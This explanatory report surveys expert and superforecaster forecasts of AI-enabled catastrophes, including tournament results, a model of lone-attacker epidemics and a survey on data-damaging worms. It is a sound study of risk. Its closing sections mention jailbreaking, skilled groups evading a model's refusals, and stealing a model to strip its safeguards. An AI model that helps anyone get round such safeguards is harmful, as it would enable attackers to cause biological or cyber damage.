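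Cyberattacks share the top position here with failures that involve no attacker. If an AI system mismanaged a power grid and hospital patients died in the blackout, the disaster would be AI-caused. If a criminal group used AI to break into the grid's controls, the disaster would be AI-enabled. The effect on patients could be identical, but better software testing would mainly prevent the first kind of disaster and network security the second.

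The list has no separate entry for biological attacks, which would most naturally fall under deliberate weaponization, along with every other weapon a person might build or use with AI. That category's position suggests that forecasters did not see a biological attack as the usual way to reach 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Even someone very worried about pandemics could plausibly hold that view, because infrastructure and vehicles operate every day in enormous numbers and offer many more chances for an accident that kills 50 people. The list does not show which cause forecasters would rank first for an event with a million deaths.

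### A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity

Wave 9 also included a question with the tournament's threshold of more than 10% of humanity dead within five years. Experts answered it for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The table compares the experts' medians with the 2022 forecasts for AI.

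| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Panel experts, 2026, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Panel experts, 2026, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute summarizes the difference between the two futures as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is accurate for 2050 and 2100, but the increase by 2030 is more than twelvefold. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to serve as warnings and lead to protective rules first.

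For 2050 and 2100, the slow-progress figures are close to the superforecasters' 2022 estimates, and the rapid-progress figures are close to the AI experts'. A survey after the tournament suggests that the two groups' disagreement was not mainly about the speed of AI progress, even though these matches would fit that explanation. Participants estimated the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, first without conditions and then assuming that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labor, arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. Under that assumption, the experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', compared with nine times without it.

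The figures for slow and rapid progress are conditional, so the overall risk depends on how likely each future is. Someone who gave rapid progress a 20% chance and slow progress an 80% chance would put the risk by 2050 at 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 1%, or 1.8%. Reversing the two chances would give 4.2%. In this example, disagreement over the pace of progress affects the estimate about as much as most disagreements over how dangerous a given AI system is.

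Experts also estimated the risk of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause. With rapid progress, their median was 15% by 2100, compared with 10% for AI alone. The institute calculated each expert's ratio of AI risk to total risk, and the median ratio was about two-thirds with rapid progress and roughly 30% with slow progress. Experts with high ratios argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. Those with low ratios considered the main non-AI dangers substantial in their own right.

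That disagreement affects whether an AI-enabled pandemic counts. The institute describes the catastrophe in its question as "directly caused by AI" in one place and "AI-related" in another. A virus that a terrorist made with a chatbot's help is clearly related to AI, but many people would say the terrorist caused the deaths. If forecasters counted such cases, their 10% is an upper limit on the risk of an AI-enabled biological catastrophe of this size by 2100 in the rapid future, because it would also have to cover cyberattacks, AI-run wars and the loss of human control over AI.

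Two other questions in the wave concerned governments. Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Experts put the chance at 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034. Those who expected early action pointed to Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Others thought such voluntary restraint would make government action less necessary. Assuming rapid AI progress, experts also gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten biggest economies would become authoritarian by 2040.

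### Losses from cybercrime

Wave 9 included one question specifically about cyber harm, on how much money victims would report losing to cyber-enabled crime in the FBI's annual figures. Reported losses were $10.3 billion in 2022 and nearly $21 billion in 2025. The experts' median forecasts again depend on the speed of AI progress.

| Year | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
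| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

Experts forecast that losses by 2031 would be 52% higher with rapid progress than with slow progress. They gave a one-in-four chance that losses would reach $93 billion or more with rapid progress.

Even in a world where AI can match the best humans at every task, the median expert expected reported cybercrime losses to grow more slowly than they recently had. Reported losses grew by about 27% a year between 2022 and 2025, and would come to about $87 billion in 2031 if that growth continued. Reaching $70 billion by 2031 would take growth of about 22% a year, and reaching $46 billion only 14%. Experts may have thought that the recent surge could not last, or that defenders would also benefit from AI. But many respondents argued that AI favors attackers, because old computer systems and human habits are hard to fix.

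These totals consist mostly of accumulated losses from fraud, in which criminals trick people or companies into sending money, and none of them represents a catastrophe. Respondents expected AI to increase fraud through deepfakes, automatic selection of victims and personalized messages. If a million people each lost $70,000 to such schemes in a year, the total would be $70 billion, but hospitals and power stations would keep running. Better fraud controls at banks would do more to reduce these losses than emergency plans for a national blackout.

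The total could also miss much of the damage from a cyber catastrophe. A data-damaging worm might stop factories and hospitals for weeks without stealing any money, and companies might never report the lost production to the FBI. A high forecast for cybercrime losses is therefore weak evidence about the chance of a single devastating attack.

Sentinel, a team of forecasters who monitor global risks, has asked about large attacks more directly. In spring 2026 its forecasters gave a 14% chance (range 5% to 25%) that a cyberattack or campaign would cause more than $15 billion in damage by April 20, 2027. That is more than Halstead and Righetti's estimate of the damage from NotPetya. The question also covered attacks made without AI, and a "campaign" could include many separate intrusions, so 14% is not an estimate for one AI-enabled attack.

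## Studies that ask experts about AI-enabled biological disaster

Two connected projects from 2025 estimated how much AI changes the chance of a biological disaster, which the general panels did not cover. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed biologists, biosecurity specialists and superforecasters. The median expert put the chance of a major human-caused epidemic at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI reached certain capabilities. Righetti also modeled epidemics started by a lone attacker and estimated that AI could raise the yearly chance of one from 0.15% to about 1%.

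### The July 2025 survey

Between December 2024 and February 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, who estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The institute recruited the experts from leading molecular biology laboratories, biosecurity think tanks and workshops on AI and biosecurity. Of the experts, 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 24% in biosecurity alone and 17% in laboratory biology alone.

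The researchers then described thirteen capabilities that AI might show in tests in the first quarter of 2026, and asked what the risk in 2028 would be in each case. Some scenarios concerned written tests. In one, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about what has gone wrong in a laboratory procedure. Expert virologists with internet access average about 22% on questions in their own specialties, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. In another scenario, AI did well on long-answer questions about biological threats. Other scenarios concerned what people could do with AI's help, such as 10% or 50% of non-experts being able to produce live influenza virus.

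| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best virology team on the test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to produce influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and DNA orders | 0.4% |

The experts' estimates rose by about as much for several other capabilities, and the superforecasters gave similar answers. A risk of 0.3% a year means one such epidemic every 333 years on average, and 1.5% means one every 67 years.

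The safeguards in the last row would require AI companies to keep their most advanced models proprietary, so that nobody could download and alter them, and to protect them against jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions. Major economies would also have to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. Experts thought these measures together would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. Their estimate was similar when they assumed AI had enabled only 10% of non-experts.

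### What the conditional forecasts claim

The 1.5% is the risk the median expert would assign on learning that AI had passed the virology test by early 2026. An expert would infer from that news that AI can help with laboratory problems, and also that AI is improving faster than expected and will probably be better at many other things by 2028. The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% reflects both inferences, so it overstates how much danger comes from the tested skill alone.

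This may explain why the median risk was slightly lower for a world in which half of non-experts can produce influenza virus (1.25%) than for one in which AI does well on a written test (1.5%), even though the first sounds much more dangerous. Experts may have treated both results as signs of generally powerful AI. They may also have found it hard to distinguish between such small probabilities.

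The 0.3% is an unconditional forecast for 2028, so it should already allow for the possibility that AI gains these capabilities, although the institute describes it as a baseline. An expert who gave exactly the median answers cannot consistently think that AI has more than a 20% chance of passing the test by early 2026, because 0.2 × 1.5% already makes 0.3%. If she thinks the chance is 10%, her estimate of the risk without the capability must be about 0.17%. The capability then multiplies the risk by nine, rather than the five obtained by dividing 1.5% by 0.3%.

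Forecasters do not always adopt a conditional forecast once the condition comes true. AI matched the virologists within months of the survey, years earlier than most respondents expected. When the Forecasting Research Institute later put nearly the same question to 77 other forecasters, their median was again 0.3%, not the 1.5% that the first group had forecast if AI matched the virologists. Some may not have known about the test result, and others may have thought it mattered less than the first group had assumed.

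### How widely the answers varied

Respondents to the later survey disagreed widely. Their median estimate was 0.3%, but a quarter gave 0.005% (one chance in 20,000) or less, and a quarter gave 1% or more. Even within the middle half of the estimates, the highest is about 200 times the lowest.

Righetti reports similar disagreement on the detailed questions in the 2025 survey. Estimates of how often a novice would succeed in the laboratory ranged over several powers of ten. Respondents split into a low-probability group and a high-probability group on whether any virus that an attacker could identify today would start an epidemic. Some of this split came from confusion about the question, since several respondents cited viruses from past pandemics that would not necessarily cause a new one.

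### Righetti's model of a lone attacker

Righetti's report takes a single threat and breaks it into parts. He defines a lone attacker as one person, or a group of up to five, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organization. An epidemic is an outbreak of a contagious disease that causes more than 10,000 deaths within three years. The model multiplies six quantities:

- the number of people with a given level of education and enough money for equipment
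- the share who could reproduce a known virus under good laboratory conditions
- the share of those who could also overcome practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials and avoiding the police
- the share who would want to make such an attempt in a given year
- the chance that a released virus causes an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

The first five give the yearly chance of an epidemic, and all six give expected deaths per year. Righetti makes separate estimates for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science or engineering, and everyone else. He based these estimates on past terrorist plots, comparisons with other rare crimes, interviews with specialists and answers from the 2025 survey.

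In his main AI scenario, AI passes two tests. In the first, a randomized trial, it raises the share of science graduates who can produce an influenza virus by ten percentage points. In the second, it helps them write attack plans that a panel of national security specialists rates as satisfactory, or 7 out of 9. In an earlier study, teams with only the internet scored about 3.5. The table shows his central estimates before and after AI passes these tests.

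| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share able to reproduce the virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Share of those who overcome other obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Attempts per million people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Chance of a release in a year | 0.6% → 1.2% | 0.16% → 3.4% | 0.05% → 1.0% |

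Each figure in the last row is the product of the figures above it. Added across the three groups, the yearly chance of a release is about 0.8% before the new capabilities and 5.7% after. Righetti puts the chance that a released virus causes an epidemic at 20%, so the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from about 0.16% to 1.1%. His published figures, 0.15% and 1.05%, differ slightly because he ran 100,000 simulations that drew each quantity from a range.

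In these figures, biology PhDs account for about three-quarters of the risk before AI, although they are fewer than one in a thousand of the people counted. With AI, science graduates account for 60% of the risk. Righetti estimates that AI increases the number of people able to carry out the attack elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The risk grows only sevenfold because most of the newly capable people belong to groups he considers less likely to try.

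Part of the increase comes from Righetti's decision to double the rate of attempts among people without biology doctorates, because an attack with a better chance of success might attract more people. Without that change, the same calculation gives a risk of about 0.7% instead of 1.1%. Some of his reviewers considered the change too speculative and left the rates of attempts unchanged.

He also modeled a scenario in which AI or another tool helps people find new viruses that could cause an outbreak comparable to COVID-19. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only a little further, to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise to about 50,000 a year because the epidemics are deadlier.

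### What eleven reviewers estimated

Righetti asked six subject experts and five superforecasters to make their own estimates in March and April 2025. He chose experts whose published work took different positions. The Forecasting Research Institute recommended the superforecasters based on the quality of their answers in its survey. These reviewers could give a final answer different from the one their inputs implied, and could revise it after seeing a summary of the others' results and reasons.

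| | Righetti | Median of reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, before | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, with AI | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Expected deaths per year, before | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) |
| Expected deaths per year, with AI | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

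The ranges are 90% intervals. Righetti's interval for the risk before the new capabilities reaches 1.4%, which is higher than his central estimate of the risk after them. He is therefore less certain about the present risk than about whether AI would increase it.

The six experts expected AI to make less difference than Righetti did. Their median estimate of the number of capable people rose from 75,000 without AI to 350,000 with it, a proportional increase less than half as large as his. Their median for the chance of an epidemic rose from 0.2% to 0.6%, and for expected deaths from 5,000 to 7,000 a year. One reviewer did not see AI "solving the technical problems for a lone wolf actor", while another thought AI might have a stronger effect than most people believed. For some inputs, two reviewers' 90% intervals did not overlap.

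The survey, the model and the reviewers were not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker support than it would otherwise be. Righetti co-authored the survey and used its answers for several of the model's inputs. The reviewers read a draft containing his reasoning before giving their own estimates, which may have drawn them toward his numbers. However, he reports that he did not know the survey's 0.3% median when he arrived at 0.15%.

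The two figures also describe different events. Righetti counts epidemics with as few as 10,000 deaths, a tenth of the survey's threshold, which should raise his figure, but he excludes accidents, states and larger groups, which should lower it. He suggests accidents explain part of the gap.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

The number of biology PhDs who would attempt an attack and the number of people a successful attack would kill contribute most of the uncertainty. For each, the top of Righetti's 90% interval is a hundred times the bottom. The ratio is ten for the number of biology PhDs with enough money and four for the chance that a released virus spreads.

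He tried several ways to estimate how many people would want to start an epidemic. From past plots with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, he estimated about 0.01 attempts per million science graduates a year. From plots against American presidents, which he thought might be about as common, he estimated 0.1. Survey answers were much higher, from 1 to 100 per million for biology PhDs, but he suspected that some respondents had misread the question, so he gave their answers less weight. Using 1 per million for biology PhDs instead of 0.3 would have nearly tripled his baseline, to about 0.44%.

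The estimate of deaths depends on rare, enormous epidemics. Most of the historical studies and forecasts that Righetti compared give an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic. If he leaves out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, the averages fall to between 400,000 and 1.1 million. He settled on 2.5 million, with an interval from 100,000 to 10 million.

The 2,000 and 14,000 deaths are medians of the simulated results, and rare but very deadly outcomes would pull the averages higher. If the results roughly follow a lognormal curve, the shape Righetti assumed for many of his inputs, his intervals imply averages about four times as high as the medians. That would mean around 8,000 deaths a year before the new capabilities and more than 55,000 with them.

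Changes in ability and motive also reinforce each other. Righetti found that annual deaths stayed below 10,000 when only science graduates' laboratory success rate rose to 10%, and below 33,000 when only their rate of attempts rose to one per million. When both rose, annual deaths exceeded 100,000.

### What the model leaves out

Righetti omits states, terrorist organizations and any group of more than five people. His definition would exclude Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons before turning to sarin gas. He chose lone attackers partly because they are the least able to succeed today, which leaves the most room for AI to make a difference. States and well-funded groups may already have the necessary skills, but AI could still help them work faster or make something more harmful. Participants in a workshop described by the Federation of American Scientists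 (2026) drew a similar distinction. Several emphasized that chatbots make biological knowledge available to more people, while others focused on specialized design tools that may make sophisticated actors more capable.

The model also excludes toxins and bacteria that do not spread from person to person. Righetti argues that these agents would rarely kill enough people to change the total. Terrorist attacks with biological agents killed nine people between 1970 and 2019, and expected deaths would exceed 1,000 only with more than ten attacks a year, each killing over 100 people. He makes an exception for anthrax produced on a large scale, which could kill as many people as a pandemic, but he thinks only groups with more resources could plausibly do this.

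The model also excludes theft of a virus from a laboratory, threats to use one, and accidents. Its main results count only deaths, not illness or economic damage. For these reasons, Righetti suggests treating his estimate as a lower bound on the biological risk from AI systems with these capabilities. However, his AI scenarios assume that nobody adds new safeguards, which raises the estimate.

### Does history show that the baseline is too high?

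Critics of these estimates, like many forecasters in the 2022 tournament, point out that no terrorist has caused an epidemic and that attackers have easier weapons available. Most terrorists also want attention for a cause, and a contagious disease could kill their own supporters. Al-Qaeda and the Islamic State directed their scientists toward chemical weapons and anthrax, which do not spread between people.

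One reply is that terrorists may have avoided epidemics because epidemics were too hard to cause, and AI might make them easier. People acting alone may also worry less about harming supporters, because they have fewer. And public records may miss many attempts. The United States has had about eight known ricin incidents this century, or one every three years, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use the poison.

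The absence of such an epidemic in the past fifty years does little to distinguish an annual risk of 0.3% from one of 0.03%. The chance of fifty years without an epidemic would have been 86% at the higher risk and 98.5% at the lower. The absence does count against a risk as high as 5% a year, which would have made that chance only 8%.

The survey's question counts accidents, so a qualifying event may already have happened. Many researchers think the 1977 influenza pandemic began with a laboratory accident or a failed vaccine trial, though this remains disputed. A forecaster who accepts that explanation, and thinks the pandemic killed enough people to qualify, would count one event in about fifty years, which suggests a risk closer to 2% a year than 0.3%. The 1977 pandemic provides no evidence about deliberate attacks, so someone could reasonably accept the survey's baseline and still think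 Righetti's is too high.

Earlier forecasts do not resolve the question either. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* lists the 2022 tournament's forecasts for an engineered pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity. Superforecasters gave this a 0.25% chance of happening by 2030, and experts gave it 1.22%. The experts' figure is about 0.14% a year, which is nearly half of the 2025 experts' baseline, even though the event would kill about 800 times as many people as the one in that baseline. Either the 2022 experts were much more worried, or both groups would say that a human-caused epidemic, once started, has a good chance of becoming enormous. The second explanation fits poorly with the 2025 survey, because its experts thought human-caused epidemics were much less likely to kill more than 100 million people than the history of natural epidemics would suggest.

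### How much does practical skill protect against an attack?

Critics also argue that the information AI supplies is not what attackers mainly lack. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes access to biological knowledge as only one part of the chain that leads to harm. It cites an experiment by RAND, an American research organization, in which 45 people worked in groups to plan a hypothetical biological attack. Groups with a language model and the internet did not produce significantly better plans than groups with the internet alone.

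That experiment tested models that are now several generations old. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that newer models let people with limited biology training perform at or above expert level on computer-based tasks. This weakens the claim that AI adds nothing to an internet search. It does less to answer the point about practical skill, because the tasks involved no laboratory work, and an eight-week laboratory trial in 2025 found no significant benefit from AI.

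The specialists Righetti interviewed disagreed about how much skill an attacker needs. Some believed that even a biologist with a PhD would struggle to reproduce a virus outside their specialty, and cited new students who need months to carry out a procedure under supervision. Others thought most novices could succeed with online courses and videos. They argued that much of the evidence that hands-on skill matters comes from the 1980s and 1990s, and that laboratory work has become simpler since then.

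Righetti's figures fall between these positions. He gives science graduates a 1% success rate, within the range of 0% to 5% that twelve experts gave novices in a 2024 assessment. He gives biology PhDs 20%, well below that assessment's 55% to 75% for highly skilled individuals. The difference is largely because he expects many would-be attackers to give up early. He assumes that about a third of those who put in a month of work would continue for three months, and only 8% for a year.

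Breaking an attack into steps may also make an estimate too low. People who multiply several probabilities often treat the steps as independent, even though someone who has completed the hardest step is probably more capable and determined than average. Righetti warned his reviewers about this. He also raised his own estimate of how many people would overcome the practical obstacles, because that estimate covers only people who could already succeed in the laboratory.

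His treatment of persistence does give the critics a strong argument about AI's effect. The median survey respondent gave a science graduate a 0.8% chance of success after three months of work, 3.5% after six and 7% after twelve. Righetti combined these answers with estimates of how long attackers would persist and found that 85% of successes would come from the few people who worked for at least six months. An AI system that helped only the most patient attackers would therefore leave most potential attackers no more dangerous. To raise the overall success rate by much, AI would have to help novices succeed within three to six months, before most gave up.

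## Studies that ask experts about AI-enabled cyber disaster

The most direct estimates come from Halstead and Righetti's study of data-damaging worms, which GovAI published in July 2026. The median expert gave a 41% chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers build the tools needed for such a worm. The median superforecaster gave 15%. Other researchers have studied attacks on the US power grid and nine more general types of cyberattack, but they focused more on how AI would add to the danger than on how likely a disaster is.

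### The worm survey

Halstead and Righetti ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. They invited 33 people and paid participants about $700 each. In the first wave (July and August 2025), 13 superforecasters and eight cybersecurity experts forecast the risk directly. In the second (December 2025 and January 2026), 13 superforecasters but only four experts estimated what attackers can and would do.

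With so few experts, a few different answers could shift the medians. The researchers chose experts who were available and easy to reach, and some had also commented on drafts of the study. Respondents could not discuss their answers or revise them after seeing other people's. However, the 16-page briefing they read left out the researchers' own probabilities, so their answers are more independent than those of Righetti's biological reviewers.

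An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in software. Halstead and Righetti use the term "elite exploit" for the most powerful kind, which gives an attacker deep control over widely used systems without any action by their users. They asked respondents to compare a baseline in which AI does not improve further with an AI scenario. In that scenario, a study at the end of 2025 finds that AI enables 25% of moderately skilled individual hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. Respondents also had to assume that anyone could download the AI model and that it had no safeguards.

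The median respondents did not expect AI to reach this level until around 2030, so most respondents had to imagine a 2026 with more capable AI than they expected.

### What past worms cost

Individual hackers used to release worms regularly. A dataset that Halstead and Righetti examined lists 17 major worm attacks between 1998 and 2023, and 15 of them happened before 2009. Better email filters and faster software updates then made worms much harder to spread. The only two later attacks on the list are North Korea's WannaCry and Russia's NotPetya, both released in 2017. Both used exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed and a hacking group had leaked less than three months earlier.

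The paper treats this sequence as evidence that obtaining elite exploits is the main obstacle for attackers. No worm of comparable size appeared in the years when nobody leaked such exploits. Brokers pay $1 million to $7 million for one, which also suggests that they are scarce.

But the leak also shows that exploits are not the only obstacle. Anyone could download the leaked tools, and many lone hackers would probably have liked to use them, yet states built the two damaging worms. Even the North Korean team made serious errors in its code. An AI system that supplied only the exploit might leave many hackers still unable to build a damaging worm, although a system that good at programming could probably help with the rest of the work too. Some of the study's reviewers raised the possibility that a worm could do similar harm without an elite exploit, in which case the danger could arrive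 before AI passes the survey's test.

The damage estimates are rough. The paper puts NotPetya's damage at about $10 billion in today's money, based mainly on an academic study by Crosignani and colleagues, who added up $1.8 billion in losses at eight companies and $7.3 billion in lost revenue among businesses further down their supply chains. The paper's own calculation from a Ukrainian minister's claim about lost GDP gives only $2.6 billion. For WannaCry, the paper estimates about $1 billion by scaling up the losses of English hospitals, with an upper limit of about $4 billion.

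Two worms costing at least $1 billion between 2009 and 2025 imply a yearly chance of about 13%, and average damage on the order of $1 billion a year. With only two events, a true yearly chance anywhere from about 2% to 30% would fit the record reasonably well. The attacks also came within two months of each other and depended on the same leak, so they could count as a single event. Only NotPetya may have cost $10 billion or more. If it did, the record implies a yearly chance of about 6% for worms that costly. If it didn't, the record contains no such worm.

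Older worm attacks are more numerous, but the data on them is worse. The dataset puts the cost of the 2003 SoBig worm at $65 billion, but witnesses and sources at a congressional hearing that year gave figures from $500 million to $30 billion. Halstead and Righetti consider the highest figures greatly exaggerated. They use the older attacks as evidence of how many people would release a worm if they could, not of the cost of the damage.

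### A model of who could attack and who would

Halstead and Righetti divide attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class they estimate capability, which is the chance that its members could launch a damaging worm within a year if they wanted to. They also estimate willingness, which is the chance that at least one member would launch one if able. Multiplying the two gives *p*, the chance of an attack from that class. The chance of an attack from any of the five classes is

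1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)(1 − *p*₄)(1 − *p*₅).

Multiplying the result by the damage from one attack gives the expected damage for the year. The table shows this calculation for the authors' central estimates, assuming no further AI progress. The capability column combines their estimates for building an elite exploit and for completing the rest of the work.

| Class of attacker | Approximate number | Capability | Willingness | Chance of attack in a year |
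|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 1 million | about 0% | 99% | about 0% |
| Individual professional | 10,000 to 100,000 | under 0.01% | 85% | under 0.01% |
| Team of ten professionals | 100 to 1,000 | 2% | 4% | 0.1% |
| State with a team of 100 | 10 to 50 | 33% | 4% | 1.3% |
| State with a team of 1,000 | about 5 | 95% | 3% | 2.9% |

Together these give about a 4% chance of an attack in a year. Nearly all of that risk comes from states, because the people most willing to release a worm cannot make one. The total is lower than the historical figure of 13%, partly because the authors doubt that the countries behind the 2017 attacks would repeat them. NotPetya also damaged companies in Russia, which launched it, and North Korea has made far more money from targeted thefts than from WannaCry.

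Respondents broadly agreed with the authors that lone hackers are willing and top states are capable, but disagreed about almost every group in between. For teams of ten, the authors estimated willingness at 4%, while the median expert said 60% and the median superforecaster said 90%. For the most capable states, the estimates of willingness were 3%, 35% and 5%, respectively.

These differences greatly affect the result. The same formula gives about a 38% chance of an attack in a year with the experts' medians and about 26% with the superforecasters', both far above the paper's 4%. Multiplying medians is only a rough guide to what any one person believed. Both results are also well above the groups' direct forecasts of a $10 billion worm without further AI progress, which were about 12% for the experts and 5% for the superforecasters. Part of this gap is reasonable, since many worms would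 cause less than $10 billion in damage. Respondents may also have overestimated the formula's inputs, because it is easy to imagine one reckless group among hundreds.

In the AI scenario, individuals who are willing to attack gain the ability they lacked. The authors calculate that the expected damage from the first major worm of the year would rise by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion. Their estimates and those of the experts and superforecasters mostly agree to within a factor of ten, but the three groups attribute the added risk to different attackers.

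The model handles large classes of attackers awkwardly because it treats everyone in a class as equally capable and records only whether at least one person is willing. Suppose AI lets 25% of individual professionals build an exploit, and 8% of those can do the rest (Halstead and Righetti's estimate without AI help). Then 2% of the class could attack. If two people in the class wanted to, the chance that at least one could succeed would be about 4%. If a thousand wanted to, an attack would be almost certain. Willingness estimates such as 85% or 99% don't capture this difference well. Halstead and Righetti write that, in retrospect, a separate estimate for the number of attackers might have been better.

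### What respondents forecast directly

The survey also asked for the overall risk without any breakdown. The baseline chances in the table follow from the published increases.

| Median forecast for 2026 | Baseline | With the AI capability | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing $10 billion or more, experts | about 12% | 41% | 3.5 times |
| The same, superforecasters | about 5% | 15% | 3 times |
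| Expected damage from all such worms, experts | $15 billion | $67 billion | 4.5 times |
| The same, superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion | 3.3 times |

The superforecasters' baseline is close to the 6% that NotPetya alone would suggest, and the experts' baseline is about twice as high. Both are below the 14% from Sentinel's forecasters, as expected, because Sentinel's question covered every kind of large cyberattack.

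Respondents attributed the increase mainly to the large number of individual hackers and their lack of restraint compared with states. Some thought inexperienced attackers would be more likely to cause enormous damage by accident, because they would target their worms poorly. Others expected a dangerous period just after the capability appeared, before defenders could use it.

As in the biological survey, meeting the condition would suggest other changes too. Several respondents observed that if AI could help individuals this much, it would probably also strengthen criminal groups and states, so the added risk does not all come from lone hackers.

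In an online forum discussion titled *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty*, the Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive wrote that superforecasters and domain experts tend to be "relatively aligned" on AI-enabled biological and cyber risks. He also mentioned unpublished research on AI and cybersecurity. In the worm survey, both groups put the relative increase in risk at three to five times, but they agreed less on the level of risk, which experts put at 41%, nearly three times the superforecasters' 15%. The institute's panel of May and June 2026 forecast fraud losses but was not asked about worms, so its forecasts cannot be used to judge which group is closer to the truth.

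### Why the authors distrust the higher damage figures

Subtracting the baselines from the direct forecasts gives an increase of $52 billion a year for the median expert and $23 billion for the median superforecaster. The risk model gave only $1 billion to $10 billion. This gap arises partly because the model stops at the year's first major attack, whereas respondents estimated the damage from all worms in 2026. The researchers left out later attacks because the first one might prompt better defenses or inspire imitators, and they could not tell which effect would be stronger.

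Halstead and Righetti object mainly to the baselines of $15 billion and $10 billion, which are both at least ten times the average of roughly $1 billion a year since 2009. They doubt that worms too small to appear in the record added much, because worms spread exponentially and a few very large attacks should account for most of the damage. They call the respondents' baselines implausible and give more weight to the other methods.

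This is a good argument that small worms do not add up to a large hidden total, but very rare worms could still add a lot to expected damage. If a worm costing $1 trillion had a 0.5% chance of happening each year, it would add $5 billion to expected annual damage, but there would be a 92% chance of seeing none in 17 years. In that case, the historical average would be far too low.

Even without further AI progress, the median expert gave a 0.095% chance that worms would cause between $1 trillion and $10 trillion in damage in 2026, and the median superforecaster gave 0.1%. If we use the midpoint of that range, $5.5 trillion, each probability adds more than $5 billion to expected damage, which is about a third of the experts' baseline and half of the superforecasters'.

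The dispute therefore depends partly on whether a worm could cause a trillion dollars in damage. WannaCry and NotPetya, the two 2017 worms, both did less damage than they could have. After seven hours, a researcher activated a "kill switch" that stopped most of WannaCry's damage, and Russia had aimed NotPetya at Ukraine. A simple projection puts WannaCry's damage at $3.9 trillion if it had kept spreading at its early rate for another 13 hours and every vulnerable computer had lacked the relevant update.

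Halstead and Righetti reject that projection because defenders would have disconnected computers and installed updates, and the worm would have slowed as it ran out of new machines. Damage also grows more slowly than infections, because a company that has already closed its offices loses little more when its remaining computers fail. Lloyd's, the insurance market, has modeled severe worms that infect tens of millions of computers and cause losses of $85 billion to $193 billion. Halstead and Righetti use about $150 billion as a rough upper limit for an attack today. If that limit is right, a trillion-dollar worm is extremely unlikely, and expected annual damage is much lower than the respondents estimated.

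The relative increase seems more reliable than the dollar amounts. Respondents roughly tripled their estimate of the chance of a $10 billion worm and multiplied their estimate of expected damage by three to five. However, the same people answered both questions, so the two results are not independent evidence.

### Safeguards and a head start for defenders

The forecasts in the AI scenario are for a model that anyone can download and use freely. Halstead and Righetti also asked how two other release policies would change the chance of a $10 billion worm.

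Under the first, the developer would keep the model on its own computers, train it to refuse requests for exploits, and protect it against jailbreaks. Under the second, the public would get that restricted version while selected defenders (Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three groups of vetted security researchers) used an unrestricted one for four months. After that, anyone could download the unrestricted model.

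The median expert and the median superforecaster thought either policy would be less risky than immediate open release. Individual estimates varied widely, and some respondents expected little benefit.

Respondents generally thought that refusals would work best against hobbyists and individual professionals. More skilled groups could evade the restrictions. They could also steal the model, remove its safeguards and sell exploits to others. Watching how customers use a model might reveal suspicious behavior, but legitimate security researchers ask for much the same help as attackers.

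Several respondents doubted that four months would be long enough to find and repair so many flaws. Repairs also protect nobody until users install them. Data from 2008 to 2014 suggest that it took around 100 days for half of users to install them. The authors think that 90% of users of common software now install updates within two weeks to three months. On those figures, a head start could prevent many attacks, but only if defenders found the important flaws early in the four months. Some respondents also argued that releasing the unrestricted model afterward would undo much of the benefit.

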